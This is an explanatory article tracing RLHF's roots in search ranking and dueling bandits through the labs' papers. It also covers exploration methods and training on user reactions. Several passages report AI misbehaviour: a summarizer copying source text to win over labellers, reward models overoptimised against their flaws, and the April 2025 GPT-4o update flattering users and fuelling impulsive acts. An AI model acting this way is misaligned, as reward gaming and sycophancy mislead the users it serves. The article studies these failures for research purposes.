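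In simulation, learning to balance a pole on a cart took two judgments on average and learning to ride a bicycle took 15, compared with about 20 in Wilson's experiments. The team also taught a small humanoid robot, Nao, simple poses such as raising a hand. Reaching the target pose took ten judgments with 13 possible states and 24 with 20 states.

The table shows which of the papers used Joachims's ranker and which cited him or Yue.

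| Paper | How it learns from comparisons | Works by Joachims cited | Cites Yue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akrour and colleagues, 2011 | Ranking SVM | 2 | No |
| Akrour and colleagues, 2012 | Ranking SVM | 3 | No |
| Wilson and colleagues, 2012 | Bayesian model with a normal curve | 0 | No |
| Akrour and colleagues, 2014 | Bayesian model with limited errors | 4 | Yes |
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Neural network with the Bradley–Terry model | 0 | No |

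### From Cornell to OpenAI by way of Paris

A documented route thus connects Joachims to the 2017 experiment. Akrour's group took a ranking method and its software from him, and Christiano's group says that it followed Akrour's. But such a chain shows influence only if something recognisable is carried through every step, because citations can connect almost any two machine learning papers given enough steps in between.

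Joachims clearly contributed to the first step, since the 2011 and 2012 papers name his work as the source of their central calculation. Kaufmann and colleagues trace modern RLHF to that 2011 paper and to one by Cheng and others from the same year, so a tool built at Cornell helped produce one of the field's two founding works. But the tool was for learning from ordered pairs, not specifically from clicks. Neither the 2011 nor the 2012 paper cites Joachims's work on clicks, and their pairs came from an expert who gave explicit feedback.

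At the second step, Christiano's team kept the cycle of showing behaviour, asking for a preference, learning a score and improving the agent, but replaced the Ranking SVM with a neural network and the Bradley–Terry loss, for which they cite other sources. Akrour's group had already stopped using the Ranking SVM by 2014, and Wilson's had never used it, so the cycle did not depend on it.

The evidence that the 2017 experiment drew on dueling bandits is weaker. Among the earlier papers that led to it, dueling bandits first appear in Akrour's 2014 paper, which covers them in a survey of related work but does not use them in its method. Christiano and colleagues probably read that survey. They describe the earlier work as using hand-coded features and systems with four degrees of freedom, which fits the 2014 experiments better than those of 2012, where the program formed its own features and each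 problem had only two variables. If they did read it, they had seen a short account of Yue and Joachims's algorithm before they published. That makes it harder to argue that the two fields were unaware of each other, but it does not show that the team used anything from the algorithm.

The idea of valuing behaviour by adding up a number for each moment might still have come through the ranker, but here too there is another source. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning had long written the value of a demonstration as a sum of rewards over time, as Akrour and colleagues explain in their 2012 paper, and Christiano's team cites Ng and Russell's 2000 work in that field.

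## What the labs cited when they moved to language models

The 2017 paper cited nothing on search. OpenAI's researchers then applied its method to text, and in 2020 they credited search research in one sentence. They left that sentence out of the InstructGPT paper two years later.

### From ratings to choices

When Ziegler and colleagues brought the method to language models in 2019, they first asked labellers to rate each text from 1 to 10. A rating can in principle convey more than a choice, but ratings proved hard to use. Two good labellers often used the scale differently, so the team had to adjust their ratings before combining them. If most texts earned a 7 or an 8, a careless worker who always gave one of those numbers might pass the quality checks. As the model improved, labellers got used to better texts and their ratings drifted. The team then asked labellers to pick the best of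 four texts instead, and tests on artificial tasks showed that comparisons were almost as useful as ratings.

Joachims and his colleagues had run into a similar problem with LASER, where clicks looked much the same for good and bad lists. Ziegler and colleagues do not mention this work, and their references include nothing on learning to rank, clicks or dueling bandits. Two of the titles they cite contain the word "bandit", but both papers are about machine translation. They attribute the switch to their own trials and write that they follow Christiano's 2017 paper in asking for choices. The two groups therefore seem to have found the same weakness in absolute judgments independently.

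The new method worked well for style. After training on 5,000 choices, the model wrote continuations that people preferred to the original model's in 88% of comparisons for cheerful text and 86% for vivid description. It worked less well for summaries. With 60,000 labels, the model learned to copy whole sentences from the source text. Labellers still preferred its summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers mainly checked for copying, a quick way to check accuracy. When an author and a labeller each chose the best of four Reddit summaries, they agreed 38% of the time, compared with 61% for two authors and 25% for random choices.

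### One sentence about learning to rank

To get better judgments, Stiennon and colleagues trained their labellers, answered their questions in a chat room and dismissed those who did worst. A labeller first wrote down what she understood from each of two summaries without seeing the original post. She then read the post and marked on a nine-point scale which summary was better and how sure she was. The reward model's loss used only which summary she preferred, not how sure she was. Labellers now agreed with researchers 77% of the time on a sample of pairs, about as often as researchers agreed with one another.

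The team collected 64,832 comparisons and got much better results than in 2019. Labellers preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to those written by Reddit users 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a much larger model that had only imitated people's summaries. A model with 6.7 billion parameters won about 65% of the time, even after the team corrected for the length of its summaries.

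The reward model had flaws that this training could exploit. It was biased towards long summaries. When a person had improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model scored the improved version higher 62.6% of the time, while other people preferred it 76.4% of the time. In a separate test, the team optimised models more and more strongly against an earlier reward model. The summaries improved at first and then got worse, until those with higher predicted scores were less likely to please people.

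In their section on related work, Stiennon and colleagues write: "Our reward modeling approach was developed in prior work on learning to rank." They support this with five references:

- Tie-Yan Liu's 2011 textbook on learning to rank
- a 1989 paper by Norbert Fuhr on scoring functions for search
- a 1994 paper by Bartell, Cottrell and Belew on combining several search systems
- Joachims's 2002 paper on training a search engine with clicks
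- the 2005 eye-tracking study by Joachims and colleagues

They cite Fuhr and Bartell for rankers that learn from explicit feedback, and the two Cornell papers for rankers that learn from clicks. They cite nothing on dueling bandits.

### InstructGPT's rankings

Long Ouyang, Jeff Wu, Ryan Lowe and Paul Christiano helped write the 2020 paper and also worked on InstructGPT. The 2020 paper listed fields in which others had trained models on human feedback: dialogue, translation, semantic parsing, story generation, review generation and evidence extraction. A sentence on learning to rank followed. The InstructGPT paper gives the same list in the same order but omits that sentence. It cites none of the five search references and no other work on search ranking or dueling bandits.

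The 2022 paper gives a different origin, describing RLHF as "originally developed for training simple robots in simulated environments and Atari games" and citing Christiano's 2017 paper and a 2018 sequel. The two accounts are compatible, because the 2020 sentence is about the reward model and the 2022 sentence is about the whole procedure. But a reader who knew only the later paper would assume that the history began in 2017.

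InstructGPT's training was in one respect closer to search than the summarisation work had been, because contractors ranked whole lists of answers. They ranked four to nine answers per prompt, so the 33,207 training prompts yield between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all these pairs together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data, fitting the training examples too closely to judge new ones well. Each answer in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs, so one pass could adjust the model to the same answer eight times.

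They solved this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together. The reward model scores each answer once, and that score is used in every pair containing the answer. Suppose a contractor ranks three answers A, B and C, best first, and the reward model gives them scores of 2, 1 and 0. The pairwise logistic loss is 0.31 for A over B, 0.31 for B over C and 0.13 for A over C. Training minimises the average, 0.25. This pushes A's score up and C's down, but B's gets no net push because its pairs with A and C push it equally hard in opposite directions. Averaging over the pairs also keeps a prompt with nine answers from counting six times as much as a prompt with four.

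Burges had described much the same shortcut for RankNet in 2010. For each page, he added up how far all its pairs would move it up or down the ranking, then adjusted the network once per query, so training time grew roughly in proportion to the number of pages instead of its square. Ouyang and colleagues do not cite him. They could easily have found the shortcut themselves, since anyone who breaks a long ranking into pairs will see the same items recur.

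### The nearest predecessor

Anthropic's *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) likewise gives the pairwise logistic loss and credits it to Christiano's 2017 paper. Dario Amodei and Tom Brown helped write both papers. The Anthropic team also used this loss to rate its own chatbots, fitting Elo ratings to about 6,000 choices that contractors made between the answers of two models. A model with a 100-point lead wins 64% of the time. This is again the Bradley–Terry model, but the paper does not cite Bradley and Terry.

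Askell and colleagues first trained their reward models on millions of pairs from public websites, using Stack Exchange answers, Reddit comments and Wikipedia edits that other editors had reverted, and then on small sets of human choices. The website data resembled clicks more than contractors' judgments do, because the people who produced it were using the sites for their own purposes, as Joachims's searchers had been. But the team cites none of the five search works from the 2020 paper.

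| Paper | Sources it credits for learning from comparisons | How many of the five search works it cites |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Akrour's and Wilson's groups, and Bradley and Terry for the formula | 0 |
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Christiano and colleagues | 0 |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Ziegler and colleagues, a 2019 paper by Böhm and others, and learning to rank | 5 |
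| Askell and colleagues, 2021 | Christiano and colleagues | 0 |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | Christiano, Ziegler, Stiennon and their colleagues | 0 |

Apart from the 2020 sentence, the teams working on language models mostly credited the labs' own recent papers. OpenAI's three language papers also omit Akrour and Wilson, whose methods the 2017 team said it had followed. Because the references left out other earlier work too, the absence of the search literature is weak evidence that the researchers did not know it.

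DeepMind cited more of the earlier academic work. Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg had all worked on the 2017 experiment, and a year later they and their colleagues set out a research plan for reward models in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018). They separate learning what a user wants from learning how to achieve it, and argue that this helps because people can often judge a result that they could not have produced. They list preferences between two courses of behaviour as one way to tell a system what one wants, citing Akrour's papers of 2012 and 2014 and work by Johannes Fürnkranz, Christian Wirth and others. Akrour's 2014 paper discusses Yue and Joachims, so a reader who followed that reference would have been led to dueling bandits.

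By then the labs were also connecting language models to search engines so that the models could look up information. *WebGPT* (2021) describes an OpenAI model that uses a browser to answer questions, and credits Christiano and Beth Barnes with suggesting the project. DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow, the subject of *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), writes a search query, sends it to Google and bases its reply on extracts from the results. Google's ranking therefore influenced the evidence that Sparrow received. This use of search is not evidence of where the training method came from.

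### What the 2020 sentence may mean

Taken literally, the sentence in the summarisation paper means that OpenAI's way of building reward models came from learning to rank. Such a statement from the people who did the work is normally the best evidence of borrowing. Whoever chose the references also knew the field well enough to cite work from 1989 and to separate rankers trained on judgments from rankers trained on clicks. The team also changed its loss function the year it made this statement. Labellers now chose between two summaries instead of four, so the team replaced the softmax loss with the pairwise logistic loss, which had been a standard tool of search ranking for 15 years.

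However, Christiano and Amodei had also used the pairwise loss in 2017, so OpenAI did not need to get it from search. The rest of the paper also suggests that OpenAI was building on its earlier work. In their introduction, Stiennon and colleagues cite DeepMind's 2018 plan as a source for the idea of learning a reward, and they describe their procedure as similar to Ziegler's. They then list their changes, none of which comes from search: larger models, labels collected in batches, closer work with labellers, separate networks for two parts of the reinforcement learning algorithm, and a starting model already trained on human-written summaries.

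They also don't cite the search papers that would have been most useful to them. To support using comparisons instead of ratings, they cite a 2019 paper on evaluating chatbots, although Carterette and colleagues had tested the same choice on web pages in 2008. They cite Joachims's 2002 paper, whose loss is different from theirs, but not RankNet, whose loss matches theirs exactly. Liu's textbook covers RankNet, so this omission is weak evidence by itself, but someone who had taken the formula from search would probably have named RankNet.

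The machine learning conference NeurIPS published its reviews of the paper under the title *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020). None of the four reviewers asked for anything on ranking, so the sentence was probably not added at a reviewer's request. They traced the method to the papers by Ziegler and Böhm, and in its summary of the reviews, NeurIPS praised the results but found little technical novelty. One reviewer was puzzled that the reward model scores a single summary at a time, because a summary can only be better than another summary. The reviewer apparently did not connect this to RankNet, which also scores one page at a time and compares pages only in its loss function.

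The reviewers cite Böhm's paper as number 3, which is also its number in the preprint that Stiennon and colleagues posted on 2 September 2020. The preprint lists its references alphabetically, and number 2 is Bartell's paper on search. The draft that the reviewers read therefore probably cited Bartell's paper and contained the sentence on ranking, though some other paper could have been number 2 in that draft. A colleague may also have suggested the sentence earlier, as the authors thank three people for feedback on the paper.

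The authors more likely meant to credit a field that had the method first than to describe how they had learned it. The wording allows this, since search researchers had developed ways to fit a scoring function to people's preferences, whether or not anyone at OpenAI learned the technique from them. Only the authors could confirm which they meant. But all nine put their names to a paper that presents reward modelling as an application of learning to rank, with Joachims among its examples, so the four who left this out in 2022 almost certainly knew of the connection.

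### Dueling bandits in a paper from Stanford

The first paper to discuss dueling bandits, among those that developed the labs' method for language models, came from a university. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced DPO, which does not use a separate reward model.

They start from the usual goal of RLHF, a high reward r minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model π₀. For any given reward, there is a known formula for the best model:

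$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best model takes the starting model's probability for each answer y to prompt x and raises it if the reward is high. Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Calculating it would mean adding up a term for every possible answer, which is far too much work. Rafailov and colleagues instead solve the equation for the reward:

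$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term depends on the prompt but not on the answer. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two answers' rewards, so the term cancels out. The remaining formula for people's choices contains only the two models' probabilities, and a program can fit it directly to the comparisons.

For example, suppose only two answers are possible, the starting model gives each a probability of one half, their rewards are 1 and 0, and β is 1. The best model then gives them probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. The logarithms of 0.73 / 0.5 and 0.27 / 0.5 are 0.38 and −0.62. Each is lower than the corresponding reward by log Z, which is 0.62. But they differ by exactly 1, as the rewards do, and the Bradley–Terry model depends only on that difference.

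Every step therefore has a source outside dueling bandits. Rafailov and colleagues mention the subject only as background, under related work, where they cite contextual dueling bandits and the von Neumann winner, the mixture that Dudík and colleagues proposed for preferences that form cycles. DPO doesn't need this mixture because the Bradley–Terry model rules out cycles.

Rafailov and colleagues see timing as the main difference between the two fields. A dueling bandit gets judgments as it learns, whereas a language model typically learns from a fixed set of comparisons collected beforehand. That describes DPO well, but earlier practice at the labs had varied. Christiano's team asked for new judgments throughout training. Ziegler and colleagues tried both approaches and found that fresh judgments helped with summaries but made little difference to style. Collecting them during training also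 complicated the software and made the labellers' work hard to check, so the team recommended collecting large batches between rounds of training, as Stiennon and colleagues then did. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic updated its reward models and chatbots about once a week with new feedback. A system that keeps learning from judgments of its latest answers is fairly close to a dueling bandit, except that its developers do not count the bad answers it gives while learning as regret.

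The theory appeared in the labs' own papers soon afterwards, in DeepMind's work on Nash learning in December 2023 and in a 2024 paper by Swamy and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google.

### Where the histories begin

Later accounts of RLHF start at different points. Kaufmann and colleagues begin with the preference-based reinforcement learning of 2011, while the 2025 textbook on RLHF traces the reward model's loss to the Bradley–Terry model. Stanford's course on learning from human preferences also teaches bandit algorithms.

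These starting points differ partly because the accounts cover different parts of the method. The cycle of showing behaviour, asking for a preference and improving the agent goes back to the robotics papers of 2011, six years before the date Ouyang and colleagues give for RLHF. The practice of fitting a scoring function to people's judgments is older, and the 2020 sentence is the better history of that part.

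## Choosing which answers to compare at Google DeepMind

Many of the comparisons people make for RLHF add little, because both answers are poor or the reward model could already have predicted the winner. In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind tried to find more useful pairs with double Thompson sampling, which Wu and Liu introduced in *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits* (2016). The DeepMind team kept the algorithm's name and cited its source, which makes this the clearest case of a lab borrowing from dueling bandits.

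### Drawing win rates at random

Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, is an alternative to the upper confidence bound rule for ordinary bandits. For each arm, the learner keeps a probability distribution over the arm's average payout. In every round it draws one payout per arm from these distributions and pulls the arm with the highest draw. An arm with few pulls has a wide distribution, so it sometimes gets a high draw and is pulled again.

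Duels add a difficulty. Since an option's duel with itself reveals nothing, a learner that began playing a poor option against itself could get stuck. Wu and Liu's algorithm works as follows:

1. For every pair of options, turn the record so far into a distribution over the true win rate. After w wins and l losses, this is the Beta(w + 1, l + 1) distribution, which narrows as duels accumulate.
2. Calculate optimistic win rates with RUCB's formula, and count how many rivals each option could beat at those rates. Keep only the options with the highest count.
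3. Draw a win rate for every pair. The remaining option that beats the most others in this draw is the first contestant.
4. Draw new win rates for every option against the first contestant, which gets exactly one half against itself. Leave out any option that almost certainly beats it, since that duel would reveal nothing new. The highest draw is the second contestant.
5. Hold the duel and record the result.

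Suppose there are three options, and each pair has met 20 times.

| Pair | Record | First draw | Second draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 12 wins in 20 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| A against C | 14 wins in 20 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| B against C | 11 wins in 20 | 0.48 | not needed |

After so few duels, step 2 excludes nobody. In the first draw A beats both rivals, so A is the first contestant. In the second draw B has a win rate of 0.53 against A, C has 0.36, and A has 0.50 against itself. B's rate is the highest of the three, so A plays B. If B had drawn 0.44, A would have played itself. With this record, B has a 19% chance of drawing a rate above 0.50. If A had won 120 of 200 duels, the chance would be 0.2%, so the learner stops testing B as the evidence against it grows.

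Wu and Liu explain step 2 with an extreme case in which the best option beats each rival only 50.1% of the time, while the runner-up always beats every option except the best. In most draws the runner-up beats more options, so without step 2 it could remain the first contestant for a very long time. In their experiments, however, step 2 seldom excluded anything.

Wu and Liu proved that when a Condorcet winner exists, regret is at most of the order of K log T + K² log log T. The second term grows very slowly with T. After a million rounds, log T is about 14 and log log T is 2.6. In tests on five rankers from a Microsoft search dataset, their algorithm had lower regret than nine earlier ones, including RUCB, Beat the Mean and Sparring. On five other rankers with no Condorcet winner, one competing algorithm did better until Wu and Liu changed how theirs breaks ties.

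### Ten reward models and a hundred answers

A language model can write too many different answers for a learner to keep a win record for each. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) instead used an epistemic neural network, a reward model that also represents how uncertain its scores are. It had ten small networks on top of Google's language model Gemini Nano. Each started from different random weights, and a penalty for moving away from those weights kept the ten from becoming too alike. The networks should give similar scores where there is plenty of data, but they can differ elsewhere.

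For each prompt, Gemini Nano wrote 100 candidate answers. The program picked one of the ten networks at random and took the answer that network scored highest. It then chose a second answer the same way. If the two answers were the same, it repeated the second choice up to 30 times, and if they still matched, it used a random answer as the second.

If seven networks put answer A first, two put B first and one puts C first, the program compares A with B about 64% of the time, A with C 31% and B with C 5%. It almost never picks an answer that no network puts first.

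This is similar to Wu and Liu's algorithm but simpler. If win rates come from scores, as in the Bradley–Terry model, the answer with the highest score beats the most others and also has the highest win rate against any given opponent. Steps 3 and 4 then both pick the top answer under a random draw of the scores. Dwaracherla and colleagues dropped the confidence bounds and did not compare an answer with itself. Their version also cannot represent cycles, which Wu and Liu's can because it draws each pair's win rate separately.

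They compared the method with three others:

- Passive exploration takes two answers from the language model at random.
- Boltzmann exploration uses a single reward model and favours answers with high scores.
- Infomax takes the pair on which the networks' predictions of the winner vary most.

The preferences came from a simulated judge, a reward model that the team based on Gemini Pro, which is larger than Gemini Nano, and trained on Anthropic's collection of human choices. The judge picked winners at random, with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry model. On choices it had not seen, it agreed with people about 75% of the time. To measure progress, the team had Gemini Nano write 100 answers to each of 2,048 new prompts. They took the answer scored highest by the reward model learned from the judge's choices, and had the judge compare it with an ordinary Gemini Nano answer.

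Double Thompson sampling did best. It needed about a tenth as many comparisons to match the level that passive exploration reached with 30,000. Infomax learned very quickly at first but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it uses comparisons to reduce uncertainty that doesn't matter. If the networks disagree about which of two bad answers is worse, infomax may select that pair for comparison, although neither answer would ever be the final choice.

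The tenfold saving depends on conditions that favoured the learner. The simulated judge followed the same Bradley–Terry formula that the reward models assumed, and its preferences never changed. Gemini Nano did not learn. The program only became better at choosing among the model's answers, and all four methods eventually levelled off.

### Users and paid labellers

Dwaracherla and colleagues call their problem a contextual dueling bandit and cite Yue and Dudík for it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, set out the correspondence in full. The prompt is the context, the possible answers are the options, and the person who judges them is the user. If y* is the best answer to prompt x and r is the true reward behind people's choices, the regret from comparing y with y′ is

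$$R = r(x, y^*) - \tfrac{1}{2}\left[ r(x, y) + r(x, y') \right]$$

This regret matters when a chatbot learns while serving customers, but not when a company pays labellers and only needs a good model at the end. Liu and colleagues, who worked at Sea AI Lab and two universities in Singapore, object that DeepMind used an algorithm designed for the first case but judged it by the quality of the final model, which is the standard for the second.

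Liu and colleagues tested the distinction with three rules. The first was double Thompson sampling. The second also used a randomly chosen reward model to pick the first answer, but paired it with the answer whose chance of beating it was most uncertain. The third chose the most uncertain pair overall. During training, double Thompson sampling showed the judge the best answers and the third rule showed the worst. But when they measured the trained model, it had improved fastest under the second rule, followed by the third, and slowest under double Thompson sampling.

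Unlike DeepMind's 2024 system, theirs also trained the language model as judgments came in. In tests on summaries of Reddit posts, again with simulated judges, it needed between a fifth and a half as many comparisons as random selection, using models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters. In a version that kept the language model fixed, as DeepMind's did, progress stopped once the reward model had learned what it could from that model's answers.

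### Fewer than 20,000 labels

Several of the same DeepMind researchers returned to the problem in March 2026 with *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026). They used a nine-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma and up to 200,000 prompts on subjects such as writing, coding and science. Their system used fewer than 20,000 judgments to match ordinary offline RLHF trained on 200,000. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback again supplied the judgments in place of people.

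For each prompt, Gemma wrote 16 answers, and 100 small networks predicted the winner of every possible pair. The judge then saw the pair on which the predictions varied most. This method replaced double Thompson sampling in the system. It is essentially infomax, which had performed worse than double Thompson sampling two years earlier. Christiano's team used a similar method in 2017 with three predictors and got mixed results.

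Asghari and colleagues do not explain the change. In Liu's experiment, choosing uncertain pairs worked better when only the final model counted, which suggests one reason. The candidate answers may also matter. In 2024 infomax chose from 100 answers by a model that never improved, and many of them were presumably bad. In 2026 it chose from 16 answers by a model that improved after every 64 judgments, so disagreement was more likely to involve good answers.

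Choosing pairs was also only one part of the new system. Offline RLHF collects every judgment on the original model's answers and then trains once. The new system updated the reward model and Gemma together after each batch. Earlier attempts at such continuous training had improved for a while and then collapsed. The team prevented this with what they call an affirmative nudge. When the reward model gives answer y a probability p of beating its opponent, the language model's training signal for y is

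$$p - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon$$

where ε is a small positive number. If p is 0.7 and ε is 0.05, the likely winner gets +0.25 and the likely loser −0.15, instead of +0.20 and −0.20.

The team plotted results for offline training, periodic retraining, continuous training with random pairs, and the full system. The other three all did much better than offline training. The team gives no figure for how much of the tenfold saving came from each part, so it would be wrong to credit all of it to the choice of pairs. The comparison with offline training also somewhat overstates the improvement over existing practice, because labs such as Anthropic were already retraining on fresh judgments in 2022.

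The paper's most striking number, a thousandfold saving, is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted the curve

$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

to the win rates of offline RLHF and of the full system, where n is the number of labels and a and b are fitted separately for each. Extending both curves, they predict that a million labels will do the work of a billion. A billion is 5,000 times the largest number they tested. The formula assumes that both methods will approach a 100% win rate if they get enough labels, whereas the 2024 curves had flattened out.

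Small errors in the fit would also greatly change the predicted saving. The prediction implies that to match a 50-fold increase in labels, from 20,000 to a million, offline RLHF would need a 5,000-fold increase, which is roughly 50 to the power of 2.2. If the true exponent were 1.9, the saving at a million labels would be about 340-fold.

The 2026 paper describes the 2024 work and two other studies as treating the problem as an "active contextual dueling bandit", but it does not cite Wu and Liu, Yue or Dudík. A reader could still find them through the 2024 paper. As with InstructGPT, a lab's later paper cites the lab's earlier work but not the academic source behind it. Here, though, the later system had also stopped using the algorithm from that source.

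Neither DeepMind team reports using its method to train a model for release, and neither tested it with people judging the answers as the system learned. The savings may therefore be smaller with judges who get tired, misread an answer or have tastes that no single score can describe.

### Learning without deliberate exploration

Some recent theory suggests that a system may not need to choose its comparisons so carefully. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, analysed a learner that acts on its current estimates. In each round, one answer comes from the model that looks best so far and the other from the starting model. Regret in each round is how far the current model falls short of the best possible one on RLHF's objective, which is the reward minus the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Wu and colleagues proved that total regret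 grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, both under the Bradley–Terry model and when preferences can form cycles. They trace the theory of the second case back to dueling bandits.

In an ordinary bandit, a learner like this may permanently stop trying the best arm after an unlucky start. The penalty prevents this by keeping the model from dropping any answer completely. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the penalty has strength β, the best model's probability for an answer is between e^(−1/β) and e^(1/β) times the starting model's. With β equal to 1, an answer that the starting model writes 10% of the time will still appear at least 3.7% of the time, however low its estimated reward.

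With a weak penalty, this protection nearly disappears. The regret bound contains the factor e^(1/β), which is 2.7 when β is 1. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, note that InstructGPT worked best with β around 0.01 or 0.02. At 0.02 the factor is about 5 × 10²¹, which makes the bound too loose to be useful for any number of comparisons that people could make. In Wu and colleagues' simulations, which used six options and a β of 1, greedy sampling had only slightly more regret than methods that explore deliberately.

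Li and Yan mainly criticize a family of methods that explore by optimism. Such a method looks for a reward function that fits the comparisons so far and also implies a large improvement over a fixed baseline. Suppose answer A has a true reward of 1, B and C have 0, and the baseline mostly gives answer A. The implied improvement is greatest if A's reward is very low and B's or C's is very high. Unless an early comparison includes A, no data contradict this, and the model almost stops writing A. It keeps comparing B with C, which reveals nothing about how either compares with A.

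Li and Yan proved that this failure occurs with a probability of at least 16% and can last for ½e^(R/β) rounds, where R is the largest reward the method allows for. If R is 20 times β, that is about 240 million comparisons.

Taking the second answer from the starting model, as greedy sampling does, does not always solve this problem. In Li and Yan's other example, the starting model nearly always writes a bad answer. The two good answers beat it almost every time, so the comparisons never show which of the two is better. Li and Yan proved this for optimistic methods, but greedy sampling would have the same problem, because two answers that win every comparison would get the same top score.

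These results are compatible with logarithmic regret, because a bound with a factor of e^(1/β) still allows a learner to make no progress for an exponentially long time before regret slows to logarithmic growth. But the practical advice conflicts when the penalty is weak, as it was for InstructGPT. Li and Yan recommend comparing an answer from the current model with one from the previous version, which keeps the second answer reasonably good. They proved that regret then grows no faster than T^((β+1)/(β+2)), or roughly the square root of T when β is small, with no exponential factor. Their proof covers a fixed list of answers to a single prompt.

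*Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains more generally why a weak opponent is a problem. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an answer that leads by 5 points wins 99.3% of the time, and one that leads by 8 wins 99.97%. It would take hundreds of comparisons to tell these apart. An answer with no lead wins 50% of the time and one that leads by 3 wins 95%, a difference that a handful of comparisons can usually detect.

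Their algorithm therefore takes the answer with the highest estimated reward and pairs it with another that also scores well, but where the difference in reward between the two is uncertain. In earlier results, the part of the regret that grows with the square root of T contained a factor exponential in the range of rewards. Zhang and colleagues removed the factor from that part, though it remains in a term that grows only logarithmically. The algorithm must search all plausible reward functions in every round, which would take a great deal of computation for a language model.

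The proof depends on counting the regret of both answers. If both are nearly as good as the best one, the gap between them must be small, and the comparison is informative. A lab that pays its labellers therefore has a reason to avoid bad answers even though no customer sees them. Double Thompson sampling avoids them, but it may pair two answers whose order is already fairly clear. The rule that worked best for Liu and colleagues with paid labelling is closer to Zhang's, because both pair a promising answer with a second answer chosen for uncertainty.

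## Training chatbots on their users' reactions

Joachims trained his search engine on the clicks of people who were looking for something. The labs that developed RLHF dropped this part of the search tradition and paid people to judge answers instead. Companies with popular chatbots only later started to train on what users do of their own accord, such as tapping a thumbs-up, complaining or editing a draft.

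### What paid labellers provide

The simulated robots that Christiano's team trained in 2017 had no users, so the team had to recruit judges. But paying labellers has advantages even for a company with millions of users. The company can tell labellers what counts as a good answer and choose what they compare. It can also check whether they agree, as OpenAI did for its summaries.

Meta uses this control for the chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how annotators choose the more engaging of two replies. The team leaves out pairs that differ too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model doesn't simply learn to prefer long replies.

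Nie and colleagues also had three annotators judge the same pairs. When tested on pairs where all three agreed, a reward model's accuracy rose from 67% to 71% with training. When the test used one annotator's label per pair, accuracy stayed at about 59–60%, because the labels were too noisy to show the improvement. Reward models trained on single labels did about as well as those trained on unanimous ones, so in this experiment agreement among annotators mattered more for testing than for training.

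The drawback is that labellers are not the users. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) object in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* that labellers judge isolated requests in an unnatural setting, and that the amount of data depends on the labelling budget rather than on how much people use the system. Labellers also have to guess what someone else wanted from an answer, as judges of search results do.

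### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Over 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday 27 April OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

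OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and this update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included changes related to memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

For example, suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.3 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.7. The frank answer ranks higher on the main signal alone, but if the thumbs signal makes up 40% of the total, the flattering answer ranks higher, with 0.64 against 0.60.

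OpenAI says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift. It does not attribute the shift to the thumbs ratings alone, and its account includes no experiment that separates their effect from that of the other changes.

Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But such tests at OpenAI measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so they were a poor check on a model trained to get thumbs-up ratings. The release process had no specific test for sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response. It has since committed to blocking a release over such concerns even when the user tests look good. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too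 much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

### Meta's heart reactions

The best public experiment on this kind of training comes from Meta. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart reactions people can add to messages from the Meta AI chatbot. They call these reactions implicit feedback, though they fall between a click and a rating, since the user gives an opinion without being asked. About one message in a thousand gets a heart.

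The team chose hearts partly because hearts predicted whether new users would still be active in their second week. If a user's share of messages with hearts was ten percentage points higher on the first day, the odds of staying were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-ups. This is only a correlation, and people who already like the chatbot may both give more hearts and stay longer.

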